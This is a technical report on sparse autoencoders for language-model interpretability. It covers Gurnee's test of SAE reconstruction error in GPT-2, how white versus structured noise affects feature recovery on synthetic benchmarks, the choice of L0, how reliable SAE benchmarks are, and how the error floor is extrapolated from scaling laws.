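If the SAE's error were unimportant noise, replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction should disturb the language model about as much as a random change of the same length. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 768-dimensional activations, using public SAEs with about 24,600 latents and 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee measured the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities agree and grows as they differ.

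Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. It raised the model's loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and called the result pathological because an SAE with lower reconstruction error might not be more faithful.

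Gurnee found that shrinkage did not cause the gap. Errors building up over many tokens did not cause it either, since the ratio stayed above 2 when only one token's activation changed. The gap also did not come from a few extreme tokens, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted. But the size of the gap varied a lot between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random perturbations for each of several tokens and found that the SAE's effect was often close to the random average and often far above it. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too.

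Commenters proposed that the gap between SAE error and random error might be a good sign. On one account, later layers read the activation along particular feature directions and ignore small changes in each reading. They would then ignore a random vector, which changes every reading slightly, but not an error concentrated on a few features, which changes a few readings by a lot. Gurnee replied that the SAE's error should then be far worse than random on every token, and it was not.

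Another explanation, which Gurnee had listed as a possibility, requires no features at all. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may be more sensitive in those directions. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output responds to movement in each direction. For noise of length $\varepsilon$ with covariance $\Sigma$, the average is about

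$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)} .$$

Suppose the model responds equally to a tenth of the directions and ignores the rest, and that activations have 30% of their variance in that tenth. White noise has 10% of its squared length in those directions, while noise with the activations' covariance has 30% there and raises the KL divergence three times as much. These numbers are invented, and real perturbations may be too large for the approximation. The example shows only that matching the activations' covariance can be enough to produce a ratio in Gurnee's range.

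### The dispute over the baseline

Engels and colleagues say two follow-up studies showed that Gurnee's effect disappears under a better comparison. This claim is too strong, and only one of the two studies tested SAE errors.

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) studied how the model responds as they push an activation further from its original value. The output hardly changes at first, then changes quickly. They call the flat region an activation plateau. Pushing towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than pushing towards a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They took this as a sign that real feature directions matter more to the model than random ones.

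*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. Pushing from the original activation $x$ towards a target $t$ means moving along $t - x$, which partly subtracts $x$. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved along the difference of two other vectors, $t_1 - t_2$, taken either from real activations or from the matched normal distribution. They repeated the experiment at layer 6 with 2 million tokens.

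Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than those that didn't. With this effect removed, real and normally distributed directions changed the output by nearly the same amount, and the normally distributed ones still changed it more than white noise did. In a later note on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, the author says this made them less confident in the post's result about sensitive directions.

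Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test with the new comparison directions. They confirmed that white noise affects the model much less than an SAE's error of the same length. The new directions generally had an effect closer to that of the SAE's error, and at layer 6 the two effects were almost the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. But the agreement varied considerably between layers, which they left as an open question. These results are averages over tokens in one small model.

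At layer 6, the difference of two draws from the matched normal distribution disturbed the model about as much as the SAE's error did. This difference is coloured Gaussian noise, which has no features and whose direction doesn't depend on the input. Gurnee's gap is therefore evidence that the error isn't white, but not that it consists of features or that the SAE is faulty. Comparing the error with white noise can make ordinary differences in variance between directions look pathological.

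The test also can't show that the error is independent coloured noise. Each comparison perturbation has the same length as the SAE's error on that token, so its size depends on the input in the same way as the error's, a dependence the norm test detects.

The length of an error also poorly predicts its effect on the model. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which minimise the change in the model's output as well as the reconstruction error. These SAEs leave long error vectors, but the output changes little until the error is stretched past a length of about 50. Among ordinary SAEs, errors of the same length had a stronger effect when they came from sparser SAEs.

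Later work on bypass adds some evidence from newer models. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, bypass reduced the increase in model loss caused by SAE reconstruction by up to 44%. In those cases, part of the harm came from how the SAE handled a single high-variance direction. They did not compare the remaining error with random perturbations. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, which reports on a 2025 fellowship project, investigates the mechanism behind the plateaus but does not examine SAE errors.

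### What artificial activations have to match

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of perturbation to test whether sums of SAE latents behave like real activations. They pushed 1,000 real activations at layer 1 towards different targets and recorded the distance at which the final layer's activation changed fastest.

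One type of target replaced each latent active on the original input with another that fires about as often, and kept the coefficients. A second type also matched the angle between each latent's direction and that of the strongest latent. The last column of the table gives the largest gap between each target's cumulative distribution of distances and that of the real activations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

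| Target | Average distance of fastest change | Gap from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 |
| Normal distribution with matched covariance | 26.2 | 0.45 |
| Latents with matched firing rates | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Latents with matched firing rates and angles | 21.7 | 0.11 |

Matching firing rates left a gap, and matching the angles between latents removed most of it. Some of this improvement occurred because the targets with matched angles were closer to the original activations. When Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance, the difference between the two kinds of artificial target shrank. All four targets involve subtracting the original activation, so the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found applies here too and may explain part of the difference between the first two rows.

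In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues started from the artificial activations and moved them towards random ones. Real activations had wider plateaus around them than any of the artificial ones, including those with matched angles. The artificial activations lack the part of a real activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, but their tests indicated that this omission contributed very little to the difference. A generator could therefore add a realistic noise term and still miss something about how features combine in real activations.

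## How the type of noise changes feature-recovery scores

White noise makes every feature somewhat harder to detect, and no encoder can avoid it. Structured noise of the same total variance, concentrated in a few directions, badly damages recovery of the features that lie along them, but it can leave the rest almost untouched if the encoder learns to ignore those directions. A search of preprints found no experiment that trains SAEs on one planted dictionary under white noise and again under noise matched to the covariance of activations, so the comparison below is this report's own calculation. The experimental results on interference, reconstruction and sparsity all come from data without a random noise term.

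### White noise in 768 dimensions

Noise can make a latent fire when its feature is inactive, or keep it silent when its feature is active but weak. Both errors lower F1. Noise can also tilt a decoder column away from the true direction, which lowers MCC. Training can also assign whole dictionary entries to the noise, and those entries match no planted feature.

For example, a dictionary the size of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. If these directions are random and the inputs contain white noise with variance 1 in every direction, the noise vector has an average squared length of 768, and its projection onto each dictionary direction has a standard deviation of 1. Some of the dictionary directions will line up with the noise by chance, and the largest projection on a typical input is about 4.

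A firing threshold of 4 lets through about one false firing for every two inputs. But the planted features in SynthSAEBench have average strengths of 4 to 5, so this threshold misses half the firings of a feature with strength 4 and 16% of those with strength 5. Lowering it to 3 catches most of the missed firings but lets through about 22 false firings per input.

The lower threshold reduces precision most for rare features. A feature active on 40% of inputs with strength 5 still has a precision of 99.8%, because its false firings are few compared with its true ones. For a feature active on 0.05% of inputs with strength 4, precision falls to 24%. These are the highest and lowest firing rates in SynthSAEBench.

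White noise barely changes the learned directions if there is enough data. A latent that learns its direction from $M$ firings picks up a random error of length about $\sqrt{768/M}$. For a feature of strength 4.5, the cosine with the true direction is 0.85 after 100 firings and 0.998 after 10,000. White noise also has no direction that would justify a dictionary entry, since each direction holds only 1/768 of the noise variance.

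This noise has about the same squared length as a SynthSAEBench activation, so adding it to the benchmark would make noise about half of the total squared length. White noise at 10% of the total would have a standard deviation of only about 0.34 in each entry.

### Half of the noise in eight directions

Now keep the total at 768 but put half of it in eight perpendicular directions, and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 760. Each of the eight directions then has variance 48, and each of the others has about 0.505. If $P$ projects a vector onto the eight directions, an entry $v$ reads noise with variance

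$$v^\top\Sigma v \approx 0.505 + 47.5\,\lVert Pv\rVert^2 .$$

A random direction has about 8/768 of its squared length in the eight directions, so the variance is again about 1. Someone who measured the noise on a few random entries would therefore notice little difference between the two kinds. The table shows where they differ.

| Quantity | White noise | Half in eight directions |
|---|---|---|
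| Total noise variance | 768 | 768 |
| Standard deviation read by a typical random entry | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation read by the noisiest of 16,384 random entries | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation read by a feature inside the eight directions | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Typical correlation between the noise in two entries | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Average false firings per input at a threshold of 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

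The same eight random numbers now determine half of the noise in every entry's readout, so false firings come in bursts. On about 4% of inputs, the squared length of the noise in the eight directions is at least twice its average, and about nine or more entries fire falsely at once. An experimenter could mistake entries that fire together this often for correlated features.

A feature inside the eight directions is nearly impossible to detect, because the noise there has a standard deviation of 6.9 and the feature's strength is only 4.5. If the feature is active on 1% of inputs, the best threshold gives an F1 of about 0.05, compared with 0.92 under white noise. Even when noise is only 10% of the total variance, its standard deviation in these directions is 2.3 and the best F1 is about 0.3.

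Most features, however, would be easier to recover than under white noise. An encoder can subtract the eight noisy directions from its readout of a random feature, which removes half of the noise and about 1% of the feature's squared length. For the same feature, the best F1 rises from 0.92 to about 0.99. If the encoder adapted ideally, the average F1 would be higher than under white noise as long as fewer than about 8% of the features lay in the noisy directions. Structured noise can therefore raise or lower the average recovery score, depending on where the features point.

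### Tilted directions and wasted entries

Structured noise tilts directions even with unlimited data. When an entry $v$ fires because the noise happened to give it a readout of $a$, the average noise vector on those inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[n \mid v^\top n = a\big] = a\,\frac{\Sigma v}{v^\top\Sigma v} .$$

If the noise is white, the average noise vector is $a v$, which points along the entry and doesn't tilt it. In the eight-direction example, a false firing with a readout of 4 comes with an average noise vector of length about 20, nearly all of it in the eight directions. If one in ten of a latent's firings is false, and its decoder column settles on the average of the inputs on which it fires, the column's cosine with the true direction drops to about 0.92.

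An SAE can reduce this tilt by learning the eight directions. Training would strongly favor this, because each direction has a variance of 48, while a planted feature that is active on 40% of inputs with strength 5 contributes a variance of 6. Covering the eight directions requires 16 latents, because the noise has both signs and latents only take positive values. These latents match no planted feature, but they make up only 0.1% of a dictionary with 16,384 entries, so MCC would barely change.

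The larger problem is that noise latents use up L0. Suppose a latent for a noise direction competes with a feature of strength 4.5 for a place among the active latents. The noise latent removes more squared error whenever the noise along its direction exceeds 4.5 in size, which happens 52% of the time. In a typical SynthSAEBench run, about four of the 25 active latents on an average input would then describe noise, and explained variance would rise while recall fell. If the noise were 10% of the total variance, it would take only about 0.4 places per input.

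Covariance-matched noise can look different from this example. In SynthSAEBench, the variance is about 7 along the directions of the most frequent features and about 1 elsewhere. Matched noise making up 10% of the total variance would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 along those directions and 0.3 along most others. Both are small next to a strength of 5, so the test would be mild. Noise matched to the activations that Delisle and Tan studied, where one direction dominates the variance, would be far more concentrated.

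### What dictionary learning has established about added noise

Researchers in dictionary learning have studied added noise for longer, mostly in theory. *Sparse and spurious* (2014) analyses data made from a true dictionary plus additive noise, and proves that, with high probability, the usual penalised objective has a local minimum near that dictionary. The bound on the distance between them can shrink to zero as the noise variance does. The proof limits the tilt at that minimum but does not show that training will reach it from a random start. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012) measures the error of the learned dictionary at different levels of Gaussian noise, with training started from either the true dictionary or a random one.

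*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives the condition most relevant to structured noise. Its algorithm tolerates substantial noise if the noise is incoherent with the dictionary, meaning roughly that no dictionary entry lines up with the noise. The paper uses Gaussian noise as an example. White noise in 768 dimensions satisfies this condition well, but the noise in the eight-direction example violates it for every feature inside those directions.

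*Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) doesn't study SAEs, but it has a useful way to detect dictionary entries or coefficients that fit noise. It adds noise to planted data at signal-to-noise ratios from 30 down to 2 decibels, so that noise makes up about 0.1% to 39% of the total variance, and compares each method's reconstruction with both the noisy data and the clean signal. When one baseline, CMOD, uses many coefficients, it fits the noisy data better than the clean signal, and the paper concludes that some of those coefficients probably fit noise. The same comparison would work for SAEs on any generator that records its noise. In the examples above, SAEs on language models leave 22% to 31% of the variance unexplained, which would be near the noisy end of this range if all of it were noise.

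### Interference as noise with a known cause

In SynthSAEBench, interference disturbs a readout along an entry's own direction by about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$, as much as the white noise in the worked example, but an encoder can in principle subtract it. If the interference were replaced by independent white noise of the same size, no encoder could exceed an F1 of about 0.92 on a feature of strength 4.5 that is active on 1% of inputs. The supervised classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the benchmark's most frequent features had a higher mean F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968).

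The SAEs do worse. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, has a peak F1 of about 0.88 across L0 values from 15 to 45. The activations contain the information needed to do better, so the gap comes from how the SAEs are trained and how they encode. Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision, as lowering a threshold does.

Part of the difficulty comes from features that the benchmark's narrow SAEs leave out, which affect the learned latents much as structured noise would. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, most SAEs explained more variance, but their F1 fell slightly. This fits earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated features into a single latent because doing so improves reconstruction.

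In another run, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much a feature's strength fluctuates from one firing to the next, giving every feature the same standard deviation and raising it from 0.5 to 10. F1 and explained variance fell for every design at the high end, but MCC rose. With a mean strength of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the strongest firings are very large, which makes the directions easy to learn and so raises MCC. By a rough calculation, these large firings also raise the interference on each entry from about 1 to about 2.2, and more than a third of the firings are then weaker than three standard deviations of the interference. An encoder can hardly tell those weak firings from a chance overlap, which lowers F1 and explained variance.

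At this extreme, the early SAE design with a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why. The experiment shows that a change in the data can move the two recovery scores in opposite directions, so a study of noise that reported only MCC could miss most of the damage.

### Matching pursuit and overfitting

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest projection on the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made the allowed number of picks. This lets it account for features it has already found, which a single pass through a linear encoder can't do.

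When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the interference by lowering the dimension, with every SAE at an L0 of 25, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The other designs explained less variance. They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit chance overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

The sizes of chance projections make this plausible. For an activation of length 28 and a dictionary of 4,096 random directions, the largest chance projection is about 2.6 in 1,536 dimensions, 3.7 in 768 and 6.4 in 256. The real features have strengths between 4 and 5, so in 256 dimensions a wrong dictionary entry can reduce the error more than a correct one. Each chance match there removes about 5% of the remaining squared error, compared with 1.7% in 768 dimensions.

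Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders overfit easily, and that this may explain why simple linear encoders are hard to outperform. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the general version of this claim. Its method, ConSDL, has no learned encoder and instead solves an optimisation problem to find the coefficients for each input. It then re-estimates the nonzero coefficients without the sparsity penalty and updates the dictionary. It also penalises pairs of dictionary entries that are active on the same input and point in similar directions.

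Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on 16 kinds of planted data in 768 dimensions. The data had 3,072 to 12,288 features, with about 60 active on each input and firing rates ranging from equal to very uneven. ConSDL recovered the directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16. Standard SAEs did well with few features and fairly even firing rates, but got much worse with more features or less even rates. For a TopK SAE with equal firing rates, the average cosine with the true directions was 0.98 for 3,072 features and 0.18 for 12,288, close to the score of random directions.

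Recomputing the coefficients while keeping the trained dictionaries fixed improved the TopK SAE with 3,072 features. The correlation between its coefficients and the true ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and its explained variance rose from 0.81 to 0.92. With 12,288 features, the correlation stayed at 0.02. Recomputing the coefficients thus helped only when the dictionary was already good.

Choi and colleagues' data has somewhat more interference relative to feature strength than SynthSAEBench, so expressive encoding doesn't necessarily overfit interference. The important difference is probably dictionary size. Recovering every feature requires at least as many entries as features, but the Matching Pursuit SAEs in SynthSAEBench had only a quarter as many, so they could fit part of every activation only with wrong entries. A noise term would have the same effect on a dictionary of any size. Choi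 and colleagues' data contains no noise, so it is unclear whether their method would also fit noise, though re-estimating coefficients without a penalty gives it the freedom to do so.

### High explained variance with few features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the widest gap between reconstruction and recovery. On the version of its data with uneven firing rates, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the 3,200 features, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most frequent features.

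The percentage of features recovered understates how much of the data they account for, because firing rates span more than four powers of ten. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. The TopK SAE therefore found nearly everything that matters for reconstruction. For the other three SAEs, the variance explained overstates recovery. The features they recovered carry about 55% of the variance, so at least 16 of the 71 points must come from entries that match no planted feature closely. Structured noise would cause the same kind of waste, but these data contain only planted features.

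In the version with equal firing rates, the TopK SAE recovers nearly all the features. The paper attributes this to the SAE's strict limit on active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

An SAE can learn the planted directions almost perfectly here and still fire on the wrong features, because about 3,180 inactive features receive interference nearly half the size of a typical coefficient. If an encoder read along the exact planted directions and kept the 20 largest values, only six or seven of them would belong to active features, so F1 would be about a third. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports only the match between directions, and by this calculation the successful TopK SAE probably still fires on the wrong features most of the time.

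The paper also reports results for its four designs on SynthSAEBench, and their ranking differs from the one in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which did best in the benchmark's own experiments. The two papers average the cosines differently, so their values aren't directly comparable, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order. The training procedures also differ. If two groups can get opposite rankings of the same designs on the same noise-free data, a modest change in scores after adding noise would be hard to interpret unless the training procedure stayed fixed.

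### Wrong L0

The number of latents an SAE may use on each input (its L0) affects recovery much as noise does. The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) have perpendicular features and no noise, so neither interference nor an unmodelled component can cause errors. One model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations between their firings. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and with an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were correct.

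The SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong directions because they reduce its loss. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE with the exact planted directions, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. If a feature tends to be active together with another that the SAE can't represent within its L0 limit, adding some of the second feature's direction to the first feature's latent captures part of the second feature without using another latent. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent learns a negative component of the second feature's direction instead. In a smaller model with five features, two active on average, an SAE that started from the exact solution moved away from it when its L0 was 1.8 instead of 2.

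Starting with too high an L0 and lowering it to 11 during training still led to the right features, but starting too low and raising it didn't. This suggests that the mixed solution is hard to escape.

Apart from any false firings, structured noise could harm feature recovery by using up part of the SAE's L0. This would happen if L0 is set to the true number of active features and the noise lies in a few strong directions that the SAE learns. In a model with 11 active features, if noise takes four places, only seven remain for the features, and the SAE is effectively in the low-L0 regime where latents mix features. White noise is more of a problem when L0 is too high, because the spare places then go to the largest chance projections. In the 768-dimensional example, these are about 4 and look like real firings. The best L0 for a planted dataset may thus depend on the type of noise, and comparing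 white and structured noise at one fixed L0 would confuse the effect of the noise type with the effect of L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 from the decoder alone, by choosing the value that minimizes the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns. In their toy models, this minimum falls at the true L0. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs for language models have too low an L0. Whether the minimum would still be in the right place when some columns describe noise is untested. This could matter for language models, where SAEs do learn directions of very high variance.

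### Benchmark scores as stand-ins for recovery

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) checks three of the proxies researchers use on language models against recovery scores on SynthSAEBench. It ranks 35 SAEs by each score and compares the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores order the SAEs identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept using only a few latents. The classifier's accuracy tracked MCC well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87 when it could use 16 latents and each concept combined two or three features. Accuracy saturated for concepts made of one feature, exceeding 99% for almost every SAE while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

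Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. At its standard setting of ten latents, its rank correlation with MCC was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a classifier. Its rank correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where SAEs with higher MCC tended to score lower. Even at the standard setting, the exact planted dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

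When the study repeated its checks on modified versions of the synthetic data, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A metric's validity can therefore depend on details of the generator, and adding noise is a larger change than many of those details. Sparse probing seems the safest of the three metrics under added noise, because its classifier sets its own threshold on each latent and so tolerates latents that fire too often. For the same reason, its score would tend not to reflect an increase in false firings.

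Choi and colleagues suggest another substitute, agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts. Across their synthetic settings, its correlation with true recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. This is encouraging, but in noise-free data the planted features are the only structure that separate runs can agree on. If a few noise directions had large and unequal variances, every run would probably learn the same ones, and those entries would look like some of the most reliable features in the dictionary.

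## How the type of noise changes the estimated error floor

Nobody can train an infinitely wide SAE, so researchers estimate the error floor by extrapolation. They train SAEs of several widths at the same L0, measure the unexplained variance $U$ of each, and fit

$$U(m) = A\,m^{-\alpha} + U_\infty ,$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. The power law describes error that a wider SAE removes, and the constant $U_\infty$ is the estimated floor. It is tempting to take this constant as the variance of the noise in the activations. But it can be larger or smaller than the noise variance, and a fit can produce one when there is no noise at all. The worked examples below are calculations, not training runs.

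Three widths are enough to determine the three parameters. If each width is $r$ times the one before, and the unexplained variances are $U_1, U_2, U_3$, then

$$\rho = \frac{U_2-U_3}{U_1-U_2}, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{\ln\rho}{\ln r}, \qquad U_\infty = U_1 - \frac{U_1-U_2}{1-\rho}.$$

The curve passes through all three points exactly, so testing the formula takes a fourth width.

### The fitted law for GPT-4

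Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. Adding a constant made their fits substantially better. For an SAE with $k$ active latents, they found

$$U(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042\ln k\,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term, the constant, is 0.199 at $k=32$ and 0.177 at $k=128$, so each doubling of the number of active latents lowers it by about 6%. The first term is a power law in $m$ that gets steeper as $k$ grows, with an exponent of 0.163 at $k=32$. The law holds only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation.

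The constant accounts for most of the error in the largest SAEs. At $k=32$ and 16 million latents, the formula gives an unexplained variance of 0.30, two-thirds of it from the constant. Doubling the width reduces the remaining 0.10 by only 11%, so reducing it to 0.01 would take over a million times as many latents. The estimated floor is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the widths anyone has trained. However, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a power law without a constant described SAEs trained on text embeddings, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.18.

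Gao and colleagues initially expected no constant, because a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything. With latents pointing in every possible direction, a single active latent reproduces any activation exactly, so even white noise has a true floor of zero. But for one active latent to remove even half the squared length of white noise in 768 dimensions, the SAE would need more than $10^{100}$ latents, far too many to train. In practice, the floor can only mean the level at which the error appears to settle across trainable widths.

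They tentatively explain the constant by suggesting that activations consist of components with different amounts of structure, and that less structured components have smaller exponents. In the extreme case, part of the activation would be Gaussian noise. They trained SAEs with $k=32$ on 768-dimensional Gaussian data and measured an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. This difference shows that noise could cause the observed bend in the power law, but not that GPT-4's activations contain any.

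### White noise

An exponent of 0.04 means that the SAE removes some of the noise, and that larger SAEs remove slightly more. In the earlier example of white noise in 768 dimensions, the largest projection on any of 16,384 random entries was about 4, so the best entry removes about 16 of the squared length of 768, or 2%. If 32 entries each removed this much of what was left, about half the noise would remain. This slightly overstates how much is removed, since later entries fit less well.

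A TopK encoder does worse because it picks all its entries in one pass. The 32 entries with the largest projections all point partly towards the same noise vector, so they partly duplicate one another. Even with the best possible coefficients, they remove only about 30% of the noise, or 37% if the dictionary has 131,072 entries. Between these two widths, the remaining noise falls as a power of the width with an exponent of about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Gao and colleagues measured.

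On planted data, most of the active entries describe features and only the spare ones fit noise. Suppose white noise carries 10% of the variance, 34 features are active on each input, and L0 is 40. The 34 correct entries absorb about 4% of the noise (calculated in the first section), and the six spare entries each remove about 2% of it, leaving an error of 0.084 from the noise. With a million dictionary entries, each spare one removes about 3%, and the error is 0.079.

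A fit would give an even lower constant. Suppose that features the SAE hasn't learned add 0.21 to the error at 16,384 latents, and that this part falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.26. The total error is then 0.294 at 16,384 latents, 0.204 at 131,072 and 0.150 at about a million, and the three-width formula gives $U_\infty = 0.072$. So in this example, 10% planted noise produces a constant of about 7%, partly because the SAE absorbs noise and partly because the fit includes the slow decline of the noise error in the power law.

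### A bound on the noise a TopK code can capture

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a limit on how much white noise a sparse code can represent. They wanted to explain why SAEs tend to pick up simple cues, such as the word "wait", instead of the varied activity that accompanies reasoning. In their model, an activation is a fixed amount of one cue direction plus Gaussian noise with equal variance in $p$ other directions and an average squared length of $b^2$. The dictionary consists of exactly these $p+1$ directions, all perpendicular. If $R_K$ is the squared length of the noise that a TopK code with $K$ active entries keeps, then

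$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{b^2} \;\le\; \frac{K}{p}\,\big(2\ln(2p) + 2\big).$$

The proof bounds each of the $K$ squared coefficients by the largest one. Each noise coefficient has variance $b^2/p$, and a standard Gaussian tail bound shows that the largest squared coefficient averages at most $2\ln(2p)+2$ times this variance.

For $p = 768$, the bound on the captured share is 2.2% per active entry, or 69% for $K=32$. From $K=47$ onwards it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. The true share for $K=32$ is about 25%, well below the bound, because the 32nd largest coefficient is much smaller than the largest. The theorem is more informative for large $p$. If $K$ stays fixed while the noise spreads over more directions, the captured share goes to zero.

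The theorem doesn't cover a trained SAE, whose dictionary has many more entries than dimensions. If only one entry is active, the same proof works for $m$ entries of length one in $d$ dimensions and gives a bound of $(2\ln(2m)+2)/d$. This bound grows slowly with width, from 3.0% for 16,384 entries in 768 dimensions to 4.1% for 64 times as many entries. When several entries are active, the overlaps between them complicate the argument.

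Ma and colleagues also bound the noise captured under the older penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes. This penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is $u$ times the standard deviation of a noise coefficient, the share of noise captured is at most $2\phi(u)/u$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. At $u=3$ this bound is 0.3%, so an SAE with this penalty would leave nearly all the white noise in its error, while a TopK SAE with spare entries would remove some of it. The two designs could therefore give different constants for the same data.

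### Noise with structure

Now suppose all the planted noise lies in eight directions. An SAE can cover them with sixteen latents, as before, with about eight active on any input. Even the narrowest SAE in a typical comparison would learn these latents. If L0 is high enough to include them, the noise disappears from the error at every width, and the fit gives a constant of zero, however large the noise was.

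If L0 is too small to fit both the features and the noise latents, the noise latents displace features, and widening the SAE doesn't recover them. In the earlier example with half of the noise in eight directions, noise took up about four of the 25 active latents. Displacing four features of strength 4.5 leaves a squared error of about 80, or 5% of the average squared length of the activation with its noise. The noise would then cause an error that stays constant as the SAE widens, but that error would consist of missing features.

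Noise whose size depends on the input can also leave a smaller constant than ordinary white noise of the same total variance, depending on the SAE's design. For example, white noise might be present on only a quarter of inputs, and an SAE might have six spare entries per input on average. A TopK SAE has six on every input, so it removes at most about 12% of the noise. A BatchTopK SAE can use all its spare entries on the noisy inputs. With 24 on each, it could remove up to 40%.

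### A tail of rare features

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how a power law arises without noise. In the simplest version of the paper's model, each latent learns one feature, and the SAE learns features in order of frequency. If the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error from the features the SAE hasn't learned is proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. This curve has no constant term, so a fit to it correctly returns $U_\infty = 0$.

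That changes if the tail of rare features is flatter than the part of the distribution that smaller SAEs learn. Suppose the features have equal strength, and their frequencies fall with rank in such a way that the unlearned ones leave an error of

$$U(m) = 0.05\left(\frac{m}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.5} + 0.26\left(\frac{m}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.05}.$$

These numbers are chosen so that the error falls from 0.31 to 0.22 between 16,384 and about a million latents, like the curve for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. There is no noise, and the error goes to zero as the SAE grows, but a fit to the values at 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents gives $\alpha = 0.25$ and an error floor of $U_\infty = 0.166$.

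| Latents | True error | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 32,768 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| 65,536 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| 131,072 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 262,144 | 0.239 | 0.238 |
| 524,288 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 67 million | 0.172 | 0.185 |
| 17 billion | 0.130 | 0.171 |

Within the fitted range, the two curves differ by at most 0.001. The true error falls below the estimated floor only beyond about 130 million latents.

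This example requires an extremely long tail, since features ranked beyond 17 billion would still carry 13% of the variance. A finite set of features can have the same effect. Suppose 100 million equally rare features carry 17% of the variance. An SAE that devoted a million latents to them would learn 1% of them and reduce the error they cause from 0.170 to 0.168, so that error would look constant. If each feature carried 2% of the variance when active, eight or nine would be active on an average token, and any particular one would appear about once in 12 million tokens. We don't know whether language models have this many features this rare.

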